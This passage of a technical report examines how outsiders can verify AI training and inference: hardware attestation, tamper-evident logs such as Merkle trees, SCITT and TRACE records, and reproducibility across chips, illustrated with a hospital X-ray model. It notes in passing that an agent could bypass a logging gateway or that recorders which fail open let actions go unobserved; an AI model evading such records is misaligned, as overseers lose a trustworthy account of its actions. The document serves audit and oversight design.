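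Standards that rely on these environments should therefore state who may touch the hardware and how others can check this. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a verifier can trust individual devices instead of everything a manufacturer makes, because physical possession makes further attacks possible. The hospital's verifier could accept only keys from servers in one audited building. It would then reject a key stolen from a server elsewhere, but it would still accept one stolen inside the building. The hospital group's rewritten clause excluded attackers who open the hardware, so it would also need to require locked racks, recorded visits and outside inspection. These findings mean a buyer cannot assume that an ordinary commercial environment is good enough for RAND's top two security levels.

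Physical protection has improved in some places. Arm's July 2025 revision also added a requirement about attacks on the connection between a TPM and the rest of the machine. This protects the startup record, but not the scans in the server's main memory.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about governments that want to oversee the use of AI models. Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in service. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis in production, but he considers none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgements rather than results of attack tests. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms for readiness and gave five the same score as Ansari, which gives some support to the readiness ratings but does not test the conclusion about state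 attackers. The 2025 attacks make that conclusion more plausible, because a state that owns the building is an extreme case of an operator with physical access.

### Cost and availability

The protection slows language models only modestly. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured language models on Nvidia's H100 accelerator with its protected mode on and off. The overhead was below 7 per cent for most typical queries and close to zero for larger models and longer texts. Computation inside the accelerator slowed very little, and most of the delay came from moving data between it and the host. Some of the researchers worked for Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, but an independent study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), found similar results. Protected H100s lost 4 to 8 per cent of their throughput,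 with smaller losses for larger batches and inputs. On protected main processors without an accelerator, throughput fell by less than 10 per cent and delays rose by less than 20 per cent.

These figures may be too low for the hospital. A language model does a great deal of arithmetic on a few kilobytes of text, whereas an X-ray model may do much less on a large image. At 10 megabytes each, the 40,000 training scans come to 400 gigabytes. If the connection carries 50 gigabytes per second without encryption and 4 with it, encryption would increase the transfer time for each pass through the scans from 8 seconds to 100, and for twelve passes from about a minute and a half to 20 minutes. The hospital could avoid most of this delay by shrinking the images before sending them, or by loading the next batch while the accelerator works on the current one.

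Companies already sell confidential inference. In June 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic listed confidential computing services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and noted that these provide some of the guarantees a full system needs. Amazon promises that its staff cannot access the data on its Nitro servers. Outsiders can hardly check this promise, so Amazon had another company review the design. The H100 accelerator has its own protected mode, and Microsoft and Google have rented out virtual machines that use it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and WhatsApp's Private Processing apply related methods to consumers' AI requests.

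Fine-tuning is a harder case. The first cloud machines with a protected H100 had one accelerator each, while the hospital's run used eight, which also have to exchange data. Tools for proving how someone trained a model were also less mature. RAND lists AICert, an open-source tool for verifiable training, but warns that it was still under development in August 2025 and that nobody should use it in production.

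## How can the record of a run be kept and checked by outsiders?

The hospital can check a server's evidence before it releases the key to the scans, but the regulator arrives a year later and depends on logs. An ordinary log is a file to which software adds a line for each event, and anyone with enough rights on the machine can edit it. If an administrator working for the operator copied the scans, he could delete the line that recorded it. If the hospital tuned the model twenty times and reported only the best result, its staff could delete the other nineteen runs from the hospital's own log.

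*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) explains why such logs make poor evidence. An outsider cannot tell whether somebody has changed, reordered or removed entries, and has to trust the party that keeps the log. That party is often the one under examination, so it may have a reason to make the record look good.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain makes edits to the record detectable. Each link is calculated from the previous link and the new entry's hash, as in a TPM's register. If somebody changes or removes an early entry, every later link changes too, so a regulator who holds the latest link can recalculate the chain and see that it no longer matches.

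The drawback is that checking an entry can require a lot of data. To check one entry halfway through a log of a million, the regulator needs the hashes of the 500,000 entries after it, which total 16 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

A Merkle tree needs far less. The software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left, called the root. With eight entries, there are four hashes on the second level, two on the third and one at the top. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator gives the regulator the entry and three hashes:

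1. The regulator hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4.
2. She combines that result with the hash that covers entries 1 and 2.
3. She combines that result with the hash that covers entries 5 to 8.

If the root she computes matches the one she already holds, entry 3 was in the log. This is called an inclusion proof. For a log of eight entries, the proof needs three hashes because 2^3 is 8. For a million entries it needs about 20, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, and 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof.

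A consistency proof shows that a later version of a log extends an earlier one. Suppose the regulator recorded the root when the log had four entries, and it now has eight. The operator gives her the hash that covers entries 5 to 8. If she combines that hash with the old root and gets the new root, nobody has changed or removed the first four entries.

Both proofs depend on a root that the operator cannot change. An operator that holds the only copy of the root can alter an entry and rebuild a million-entry tree within seconds, so someone else must keep the roots as the log grows. Kamimura suggests publishing them regularly to outside systems such as timestamping services or public blockchains. If the operator publishes a root every hour, it can still rewrite entries from the current hour, but not older ones.

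An operator could also keep two logs and give the hospital the root of one and the regulator the root of the other. The hospital and the regulator would discover this only by comparing roots.

An outside copy of the root also helps if somebody later steals a server's attestation key. If a timestamping service received a root on 1 March and the hospital's evidence is in the tree below it, the evidence existed by that date. A thief who stole the key in September could forge new evidence but could not place it under the March root.

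### Proving that nothing is missing

An inclusion proof for the hospital's best run shows only that this run is in the log. To find the other nineteen, the regulator has to obtain every entry, rebuild the tree and compare its root with the log's. If the roots match, she has the whole log, but some of what happened may never have been logged.

Kamimura's draft overstates what the mathematics can do when it proposes to make audit trails "provably complete" by combining inclusion and consistency proofs with numbered records. These methods would expose the removal of an entry after someone had published a root that covered it, but not a run that nobody logged. Numbering helps only if the source of the events assigns the numbers, because a recorder that numbers events as it receives them leaves no gap for one it never received.

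Recorders sometimes miss events. Khare's *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed* gives examples from building a recording tool for AI agents. The recorder may start after the session does, a program that the agent launches may run where the recorder can't monitor it, or a network request may bypass the recorder. Every hash in the resulting log can be valid even when the log is missing the event that matters.

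Some recorders allow such gaps by design. *NovaFabric* (Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder for AI agents that seals each run with a signature, a timestamp and an entry in a Merkle log. By default it "fails open", meaning the agent keeps running if the recorder hits an error. This is a reasonable choice for a tool that doctors use in an emergency, but it lets an attacker who can crash the recorder act unobserved. A training job can usually wait, so the hospital could require its platform to stop training when logging stops.

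The regulator can also compare the log with records kept for another purpose, such as bills. Suppose each tuning run used eight accelerators for three hours, or 24 accelerator-hours. If the log shows one run but the operator billed the hospital for 480 accelerator-hours, the bill covers enough time for nineteen more runs. The operator has no reason to understate its bill, so this check works unless the operator and the hospital collude.

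### What ETSI and ISO/IEC ask of logs

In clause 5.2.7, ETSI requires a platform to be able to offer a protection service for AI-related logs. The service must let stakeholders submit their logs for storage, and must be able to restrict what each stakeholder, including administrators, can do. ETSI only recommends that the service prevent tampering and deletion, or at least let someone verify that the logs are unchanged, so a service could conform without doing either.

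The recommendations also include cryptographic checks, alerts when a check fails, backups, and a secure connection to a trusted third party that can store logs. Third-party storage could give the regulator the outside copy she needs. However, ETSI's note recommends it "when needed" for platforms that are short of storage space, so an operator with plenty of disks would have no reason to use it.

An informative annex describes a module that uses hashes and a Merkle tree to protect logs and their original order. But when an auditor wants to verify some logs, the module checks them itself and reports the result, so the auditor would have to trust the operator's platform to verify the operator's logs. It would be better for the module to give the auditor the inclusion proof, which she could check on her own computer against a root obtained from elsewhere. The annex does not mention publishing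 roots.

ETSI's specification, published in May 2026, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for its definition of an AI-related log, though that standard was still unfinished at the time. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft stage. An earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), defines a log so broadly that it can contain inputs, outputs, decisions, error messages, snapshots of the system's state and notes that people add by hand.

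ISO/IEC mostly adds rules for deciding what to log. The organisation must choose events according to risk and explain its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also justify the accuracy of its timestamps and specify what the system does if, for example, the log's memory fills up. The regulator could use that documentation to see when to expect gaps. The triggers for logging include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks and human intervention. One heading covers model development for audit purposes, but most of the others concern a system already in service, so they fit the hospital's daily use of the model better than its tuning run.

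To address tampering, the draft's general requirements oblige the organisation to identify its own needs for integrity and confidentiality, but they don't prescribe a method. According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German engineering association, the draft allows third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. A regulator can probably meet these conditions, but a patient who wants to know how the model read her scan may not be able to.

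### An independent log keeper

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is an IETF working group that is designing a general way to put signed statements into a log that somebody else runs. The hospital could use it like this:

1. The hospital signs a statement that contains the hash of its run record.
2. A transparency service checks the statement against its registration policy, for instance a list of accepted signers.
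3. The service adds the statement to a Merkle tree and returns a receipt that proves inclusion.
4. A year later, the hospital gives the regulator the record, the statement and the receipt, and she checks that they match.

The scans stay under the hospital's control because the service needs only the hash. The service cannot verify that the record is true, but it can prevent the hospital from replacing it unnoticed. SCITT grew out of software supply chains, though Kamimura notes that its charter allows other kinds of statement. In August 2026, Infosecurity Magazine still described the SCITT specification as a draft.

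The service that keeps the log must be independent of the party under examination. A draft submitted to the IETF in April 2026, which applies SCITT to AI agents, explicitly requires this and gives the log to an "Evidence Custodian" separate from the agent's operator. It also lets the operator remove a sensitive field before signing and keep only the field's hash. But a patient's age, for example, has only about a hundred plausible values, so anyone could hash them all and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the field before hashing prevents this.

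Kamimura's framework combines SCITT with attestation and standard signature formats. It defines no new protocol and leaves the details to profiles for fields such as healthcare. It covers decisions by deployed models, not their training, so it would apply to the hospital's daily X-ray readings but not to the tuning run. Kamimura also notes that some records must last for decades, and that future quantum computers may be able to forge today's signatures. The draft therefore recommends that profiles consider the quantum-resistant signature algorithms that NIST standardised in 2024.

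Kamimura's framework has no official standing. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts lapse after six months unless they are renewed. The first version of Kamimura's draft, from January 2026, was due to expire in July. Other drafts overlap with it. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning, which fits into both SCITT and attestation evidence. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a hash-chained log in which signatures are optional. If the log is unsigned and nobody outside holds a copy of the latest link, an operator could rewrite the whole chain undetected.

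### A TRACE record, field by field

TRACE puts evidence from several standards into one signed record. Its developers wrote it mainly for AI agents, so suppose that the hospital later turns its tuned model into an agent that fetches a patient's earlier scans and drafts a report. The sample that TRACE publishes, for an agent that processes payments, has these fields:

| Field | Content | Related standard |
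|---|---|---|
| *eat_profile*, *iat* | Version of TRACE and time of issue | EAT, the IETF's attestation token |
| *subject* | Identity of the agent | SPIFFE, which gives running programs verifiable identities |
| *model* | Developer, model, version and hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX |
| *runtime* | Type of protected hardware, its measurement and an address for checking it | RATS, the IETF's attestation architecture |
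| *policy* | Hash of the rules for the agent, and whether the system enforces them | – |
| *data_class* | Sensitivity of the data, here "confidential" | – |
| *tool_transcript* | Hash of the agent's tool calls, and their number | Protocols that agents use to call tools and one another |
| *build_provenance* | Who built the software, its hash and its SLSA level | SLSA |
| *appraisal* | A verifier's verdict on the hardware evidence | EAR, a draft format for attestation results |
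| *transparency* | Address of the record's entry in a public log | SCITT |
| *cnf* | Public key for checking the record's signature | – |

The software that produces these records is a gateway between an agent and its tools. According to its PyPI package page, *Hardware-attested MCP runtime*, the records are signed by a key that never leaves the trusted execution environment, not by the operator's staff. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (2026), by Siddique, who leads the TRACE project, explains how the gateway works.

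When the gateway starts, it includes a hash of the policy in the hardware's attestation. It checks each tool call against the policy, then allows it, blocks it or removes part of the content. It adds each call to a hash chain inside the protected environment, and normally signs one record per session. A verifier checks the signature against a key tied to that environment, and compares the policy's hash with the approved version's. If the hospital's policy allowed the agent to read scans but not delete them, the regulator could confirm that this policy was in force.

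She could not learn from the hash alone which scans the agent had fetched. She would need the transcript, which she could then check against the hash.

Some fields are better supported than others. Siddique writes that a record currently shows which tools the agent called through the gateway, how the policy decided each call, and which policy was loaded. It does not yet cover the tool's response, so if the hospital's archive returned another patient's scan, the record would show only a permitted call. If the agent bypassed the gateway to reach the archive, the record would have no entry for the call. The sample also names a commercial Claude model, whose weights Anthropic does not give to customers, so an agent's operator would have to rely on Anthropic for the weights hash.

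The sample also shows why a signed date needs outside confirmation. Its time of issue, given as a count of seconds, converts to 23 June 2025, but the name of its log entry contains the date 23 June 2026. This is presumably a mistake in the example, and a real log would expose such a discrepancy.

The sample includes the verifier's verdict but has no field for the hardware's original signed evidence, so the hospital should keep that evidence with the record.

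Much of the design was unfinished in July 2026. Siddique reports successful tests of the verifier on genuine evidence from AMD and Intel hardware, but lists anchoring in a public log as work in progress. The design did not yet conform to the IETF's attestation standards, provide build provenance for the gateway itself or support protected GPUs. Mboizi adds that TRACE does not protect against side channels or record a model's internal reasoning.

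### How neutral is TRACE?

The companies behind TRACE sell confidential computing or the hardware for it. OPAQUE contributed the specification to the Linux Foundation in August 2026, but its executives still lead the project (OPAQUE, 2026). The first announcements named the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed every mention of the coalition.

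The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE package in ten weeks. This is weak evidence of use, because automated systems often download a package again each time they test a program. Twenty projects that each downloaded it 100 times a day in this way would produce 140,000 downloads in ten weeks, even if no auditor received a record.

The format is open, and anyone may implement it under a licence that requires only attribution. A foundation is better placed than a single vendor to maintain it. However, a record has hardware backing only if the machine supports attestation. The gateway can also run in a software mode without special hardware, but a record made in that mode gives outsiders no more assurance than the operator's word.

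Version 0.1 names four supported platforms: Intel's and AMD's protected virtual machines, Nvidia's H100 and OPAQUE's own platform. A generic entry for protected GPUs is planned for version 0.2. Until then, another maker's accelerator has no entry, even if it protects the scans equally well. Vendor Z's dedicated server, which relies on a security chip (TPM) instead of encrypted memory, would also have difficulty, since Siddique says the project has not yet validated its TPM verifier on genuine evidence. A public registry with published criteria for adding platforms would be fairer than a list in the specification.

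Siddique also proposes that producing evidence should be free and open, while vouching for it at scale would be a commercial service. He compares this to the web, where anyone can create a key but browsers trust certificates only from certain authorities. He acknowledges that such an authority could bring back the concentration that an open format is meant to avoid, and that a format tends to change to suit its largest implementer.

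A hospital group's purchasing rules could therefore require a signed record of each run, logged with a party independent of both the hospital and the operator, together with the original hardware evidence and the proofs an outsider needs to check them. A TRACE record, or a record in another format, could meet part of this requirement. A rule that said "The operator shall supply a TRACE record" would repeat the mistake of naming vendor X's confidential mode.

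## What can reproducibility mean when different chips give different numbers?

Suppose the regulator has the hospital's signed record, the tuned model and the 2,000 test scans, and reruns the test on another company's accelerators. She gets 1,826 correct scans instead of 1,828. Four classifications have changed, three for the worse and one for the better. They changed because the two machines added the same numbers in different orders, and computers round after every addition. Nobody has tampered with anything, and no chip is faulty.

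### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. In FP32, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) gives 0. Near 100 million, the format can represent only multiples of 8, so −99,999,999 rounds back to −100,000,000 and the 1 disappears.

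AI models mostly use shorter formats to save memory and time. BF16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a computer adds 512 ones in BF16, one at a time, the total stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. If it adds each half separately and then combines the two totals, it gets 512. Accelerators avoid errors this large by keeping running totals in FP32 and rounding at the end, but smaller differences remain.

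An accelerator has thousands of units working in parallel, so it routinely splits up long sums. The kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip, determines how each sum is split. The serving software picks the kernel, partly by batch size. When a batch has only a few requests, it may pick a kernel that divides each sum among several units to keep the chip busy. When a batch has many, it can pick one that leaves each sum to a single unit. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the same request can therefore produce different numbers depending on what other users send at the time. Willison (2025) quotes a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that calls this varying load the main reason language model services are inconsistent. The post adds that the problem affects ordinary processors as well as GPUs.

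The number of devices matters because each device adds up its own share and the devices then combine their totals. Two totals give the same sum in either order, but with four, the sum can depend on how they are grouped. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, could give repeatable results on one or two devices but needed further changes for more. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) offers a method for keeping results the same when the number of devices changes.

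A software update can bring new kernels. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that updating CUDA, Nvidia's software for its accelerators, from version 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5 per cent, while updating from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. The matrix-multiplying circuits in Nvidia GPUs also round in undocumented ways that vary between generations (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*).

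### Most of the variation is not random

Repeated runs under fixed conditions usually give the same numbers. Cankaya ran unmodified serving software on Nvidia GPUs and got identical bits from run to run, even on A100 GPUs rented from two cloud companies. The exceptions came from kernels that use atomic additions, in which parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

Cankaya concludes that someone can repeat a computation exactly, without slowing it down, given a record of five things:

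- the model of accelerator
- the exact weights
- how the software divided the work among devices
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The hospital's record covers three of these. It lacks the division of work among the eight accelerators and the batch size during the test. The recorded batch size of 64 is for training.

The five facts are not always enough. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a model on Nvidia's GH200 that matched its own earlier run at only 30 per cent of positions. Turning on PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help. The researchers traced the problem to one library for attention, the operation that relates parts of a model's input to one another. When they disabled that library, every position matched and the model ran no slower. An operator could catch such problems by running a test twice before signing the record.

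Sometimes outputs differ because the input changed without anyone noticing. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2, a language model from Meta, inserts the current date. When tests ran past midnight, the model received different prompts, and up to 37.6 per cent of problems gave different outputs on GPUs whose outputs would otherwise have matched. An investigator could easily have blamed the hardware. A record should therefore contain the hash of the exact input the model received, not only of the file it came from.

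### How far the results move

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so with exact arithmetic each model would have given the same text in every set-up. In BF16, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, compared with zero in FP32.

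The 9-point figure is large partly because the test is short. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, and a model with a 50 per cent chance of getting each one right would have a standard deviation of 9.1 points. On a benchmark of 500 problems, the same model's figure was about 1 point. But the text changed much more than the score did. More than 90 per cent of the answers on the 500-problem benchmark diverged somewhere in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in FP32.

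Server load alone can change a model's answers. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied only how busy the server was, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5 per cent).

Cooper and colleagues compared three types of Nvidia GPU on three models and four benchmarks. In BF16, between 31 and 100 per cent of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. A token changes when rounding differences reverse the ranking of the two most likely candidates. They found that switching to another type of GPU typically shifted the gap between the candidates enough to overturn a lead of about 6 per cent in probability. Leads that narrow are uncommon, but a long answer contains many tokens and so has many chances to include one.

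Their measurements imply that roughly 2 to 5 tokens in every 1,000 would change. At 2 in 1,000, the chance that a 500-token answer contains at least one change is 1 − 0.998^500, or 63 per cent. After the first change, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can differ greatly. The hospital's model makes one decision per scan, and no decision affects the next. At the same rate, about 4 of the 2,000 classifications would change. The real rate could be much higher or lower, since an X-ray classifier's confidence scores may be higher or lower than a language model's.

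Higher precision makes token changes rarer, but only identical arithmetic eliminates them. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of tokens at risk of changing falls in proportion to the rounding error, so ten times the precision gives about a tenth as many changes.

### What identical results cost

Engineers can make a server give each request the same bits regardless of the batch by using kernels that always add in the same order. Such kernels are called batch-invariant. They are slower, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites one of the larger losses, and the figures vary a lot with the model, the load and the software:

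| Source | Comparison | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | FP32 instead of BF16 | About twice the time and memory |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode, small model on one GPU | 34 per cent more time on average |
| *IsoMoE* | SGLang's deterministic mode, Llama 3 models | Up to 52 per cent less throughput |
| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, larger models on four GPUs | 1.6 to 10.3 times the time per token |
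| Xin and colleagues | Their own method, Detent, on the same models | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |

Detent is much faster because it keeps most of the fast kernels. Xin and colleagues noticed that many of these kernels already produce the same bits for a request in any batch, and that results differ because the software switches between kernels. Detent tunes the few values that control this switching for the expected traffic, then fixes them. Results stay identical only while those values stay the same, so the record should include them too.

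Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different chips. To remove these differences, Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that avoid the undocumented matrix circuits and use only basic FP32 operations, whose results an international standard specifies to the last bit. Applied to the layers that do most of the arithmetic, these kernels gave identical bits on all three types of GPU. Every answer then matched in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the answer to one problem differed by a single token because they had not replaced the ordinary attention kernel. The method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier FP32 technique but was slower than ordinary BF16.

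### Training is harder to repeat

The hospital's fine-tuning run went through 40,000 scans twelve times in batches of 64 and updated the weights 7,500 times. A rounding difference in the first update affects every later one. Reusing the random seed keeps the scans in the same order, but it does not control the order in which the chip adds numbers.

Each update includes a backward pass, which calculates how much to adjust every weight. Many units contribute to the same totals, and fast kernels often combine these contributions by atomic addition. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes how the company removed this source of randomness. In attention, for example, each unit writes to its own area of memory, and a later step adds up the results in a fixed order. DeepSeek built such kernels for both training and serving, partly because a repeatable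 run makes it easier to find the cause of a sudden jump in the model's error.

Deterministic training is less of a slowdown than it was. According to *DASH* (2026), making the backward pass of a common attention kernel deterministic could cut its throughput by up to 37.9 per cent, but better scheduling recovered part of the lost throughput. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a deterministic kernel with which a complete training step of a 1-billion-parameter model ran within 0.5 per cent of the usual speed. Three runs of 2,000 steps each ended with bit-identical weights.

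That is good evidence that the hospital could repeat its fine-tuning exactly on the same kind of machine, but weaker evidence for the largest models, which train on trillions of tokens. Each of these runs used about 32 million. LMSYS also obtained two identical runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. This required an older attention kernel, deterministic settings in two training frameworks and a fixed method of combining totals across devices. If the hospital rented four accelerators instead of eight for the rerun, it would probably get slightly different weights even with the right settings.

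### Three grades of reproducibility

The regulator can ask the hospital for a bit-identical result, a result within a stated tolerance, or statistical equivalence. Anyone can check whether two results are bit-identical by comparing their hashes. For statistical equivalence, she has to set a margin in advance, which is the largest difference in average performance between repeated runs that she will accept.

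The tolerance must specify what it applies to. The regulator's rerun changed four classifications but shifted the score by only two scans. A rerun could score exactly 1,828 again while misclassifying a different 172 patients. The title *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) describes this problem. For the hospital, a tolerance on the number of changed classifications is more useful than one on the score.

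Showing that two models are statistically equivalent takes more than a test that finds no significant difference. Suppose the hospital fine-tunes the model again and the new version reads 1,821 scans correctly. It gets 40 scans wrong that the old version got right, and 33 right that the old version got wrong. Chance could easily produce a net loss of 7, so an ordinary significance test finds no difference. But the 90 per cent confidence interval for the loss runs from about −7 to 21 scans. If the regulator's margin is half a percentage point, or 10 scans, the hospital has not shown equivalence, because the true loss could be twice that. It needs more test scans, and it should train the model several times, since one rerun cannot show how much training runs usually vary.

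Results that differ can look equivalent when there is too little data. Yuan and colleagues recommend averaging many runs and reporting error bars when a model chooses its tokens at random. For one model in BF16, averaging 64 runs per problem instead of 16 reduced the standard deviation across set-ups from 1.7 points to 0.4.

The appropriate grade depends on the work and on whether the hardware stays the same:

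| Work | Same accelerators and software | Different accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Training a large model | Bit-identical for short stretches that somebody repeats | Statistical equivalence |
| Fine-tuning | Bit-identical | Statistical equivalence |
| Evaluation | Bit-identical | Tolerance on changed answers, or statistical equivalence for long texts |
| Serving | Bit-identical for requests that somebody may need to replay | Tolerance, or statistical equivalence for long texts |

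Fine-tuning is small enough to repeat in full, while repeating a large training run would cost as much as the original. Evaluation should meet the strict grade on the same hardware because people compare scores that differ by a point or less, and evaluation takes far less computing than training. Making every served request deterministic may be too expensive, but an operator can limit this to the requests that need repeatable answers. For those requests, LLM-42 generates text by the fast method, periodically checks it against a fixed calculation, and goes back if they disagree.

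### What a tolerance can hide

Any tolerance wide enough to allow harmless rounding may also allow real defects. Chen (2026), in *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, tested this by adding faults to the calculations of a small language model. Five kinds of fault affected how the kernel scaled and rounded its results, including one that always rounded towards zero. The test suite allowed each output to be off by one step, the gap between neighbouring BF16 values, which is the smallest tolerance that allows any harmless difference. It missed four of the five faults in every trial because they never moved an output by more than one step.

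Chen changed the model's numbers so that correct kernels had to give the same results, because a tighter tolerance would have made correct kernels fail too. The model stored its weights as 8-bit integers, and integers add up to the same total in any order as long as the total doesn't overflow. The rounding came from the factors that scaled the totals afterwards. Chen restricted these factors to powers of two, which change only a number's exponent and so cause no rounding. Two kernels that had differed on all eight test prompts then gave identical text on all eight, at three model sizes. A standard measure of how well the models predict text changed by less than half a per cent. The experiment used a single type of GPU, but it shows that a developer can sometimes design a model so that an exact test is possible.

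### Does exact reproducibility require a particular chip?

A rule that required bit-for-bit identical results on every machine would in practice limit everyone to one manufacturer's chips, even if it didn't name the manufacturer. *DiFR* (2025) points out that exact comparison works well when the model, software and device are all fixed, but that real services use several types of GPU and custom kernels.

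*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes seven requirements for reproducible builds of AI systems. In ordinary software, a build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets an identical program. Hatta wants the same for training, but if bit-identical results are infeasible, the developer must state a "reproducibility budget", which consists of the permitted numerical tolerance and the statistical test that certifies it. The developer must also either tie the result to a specific, disclosed hardware configuration or ship a hardware-abstraction layer, made up of modified libraries that replace the operations whose results vary.

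The first option conflicts less with neutral drafting than it seems to, because a standard can require every developer to disclose the accelerators it used without preferring any of them. The product's name then appears in the hospital's record, not in the rule. The practical difficulty comes when the regulator later needs the same model of accelerator and the operator has scrapped it. Software emulation may help. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduced, bit for bit, the main calculations of a language model on four types of Nvidia GPU. This approach depends on detailed study of each chip's rounding, and nobody has yet used it to reproduce the full calculation on another maker's chips.

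An abstraction layer can change which chips are worth buying, even though it looks more neutral. The kernels by Cooper and colleagues come close to Hatta's second option. They use only standard arithmetic, so in principle any maker's chip could run them, though testing across makers remains an open problem. But they bypass the matrix circuits that are the main advantage of Nvidia's H100, and as a result Nvidia's L40S ran most layers faster. If a standard required such a layer, some customers would be paying for hardware they could not use.

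Hatta acknowledges that full reproducibility is unrealistic for the largest models at 2026 prices, and suggests starting with small, specialised ones. The hospital's X-ray model would be a good candidate. But the proposal is one researcher's argument, and Hatta has not tried it on a real model.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, define reproducibility as "stability of measured properties under controlled variation" rather than as byte-identical output. They argue that fixing every seed and version often fails to reproduce the conditions of real use, where loads vary and models change. A laboratory would fix the seeds and versions for a baseline measurement, then vary the conditions realistically and measure how much the result changes. It would report the spread across runs and hardware. General standards would define the method, and a profile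 for each field, such as medicine, would set the limits.

This suits a market with many chip makers, and it tells the hospital something that an exact rerun cannot, namely whether the model will still work after the operator changes its machines. But Chen's experiment suggests that a test of stability alone would let small defects through. The two approaches work better together, and a purchasing clause could combine them:

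> The supplier shall record every setting needed to repeat the test, including the model and number of accelerators, how the work is divided among them, the software versions and the batch size. Two runs with these settings shall give identical outputs. On any other accelerator that the supplier declares suitable, no more than 10 of the 2,000 classifications shall change.

The regulator's rerun, with four changes, would pass. The limit of 10 is only an example, and a medical profile would need a limit justified by the harm a changed classification could do. Any maker's accelerator can meet the clause if it is consistent with itself.

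### What standards and benchmark rules demand

The main infrastructure standards cover none of this. Guo and Tomlinson list reduced-precision arithmetic among the features that distinguish AI data centres from high-performance computing systems, but do not require operators to record the number format. An operator could follow both their draft and the ETSI specification and still be unable to tell the regulator which format the hospital's test used.

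The inference rules for MLPerf, a set of AI hardware speed tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons, invalidate results that nobody can replicate. They require fixed random seeds but accept variation from rounding and from the order of floating-point additions. In the division meant for comparing hardware, a submitted system must normally reach at least 99 per cent of the reference model's accuracy, or 99.9 per cent in a stricter category. If the hospital's 1,828 correct scans were the reference, a system with 1,810 would pass at 99 per cent.

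For training, MLPerf measures how long a system takes to reach a set level of quality. This time varies from run to run, so submitters must run each test several times. The score is the average time after dropping the fastest and slowest runs.

Because these rules are neutral between chip makers and easy to check, they are a better starting point for a standard than requiring identical bits. However, they were written to stop companies from trading accuracy for speed, and they do not limit how many individual answers may change. A system that got 18 fewer scans right would pass, and so would one with the same score but many different errors. For a medical test, the profile would need to add a limit on changed answers.

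### Errors that leave no trace

A chip can also give a different number because it has miscalculated. Most hardware faults crash the job or trigger an error message, but silent data corruption leaves the logs looking normal.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Meta in which one core of a server's processor calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^53 as 0 instead of 156. The core got other calculations of the same kind right. The software used the result as a file's size, so it treated the file as empty and skipped it, and data went missing without any hardware alarm.

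Such faults also occur in AI training. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 GPUs, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. The count includes only cases that engineers noticed, so it would miss a run that finished normally with a slightly wrong result.

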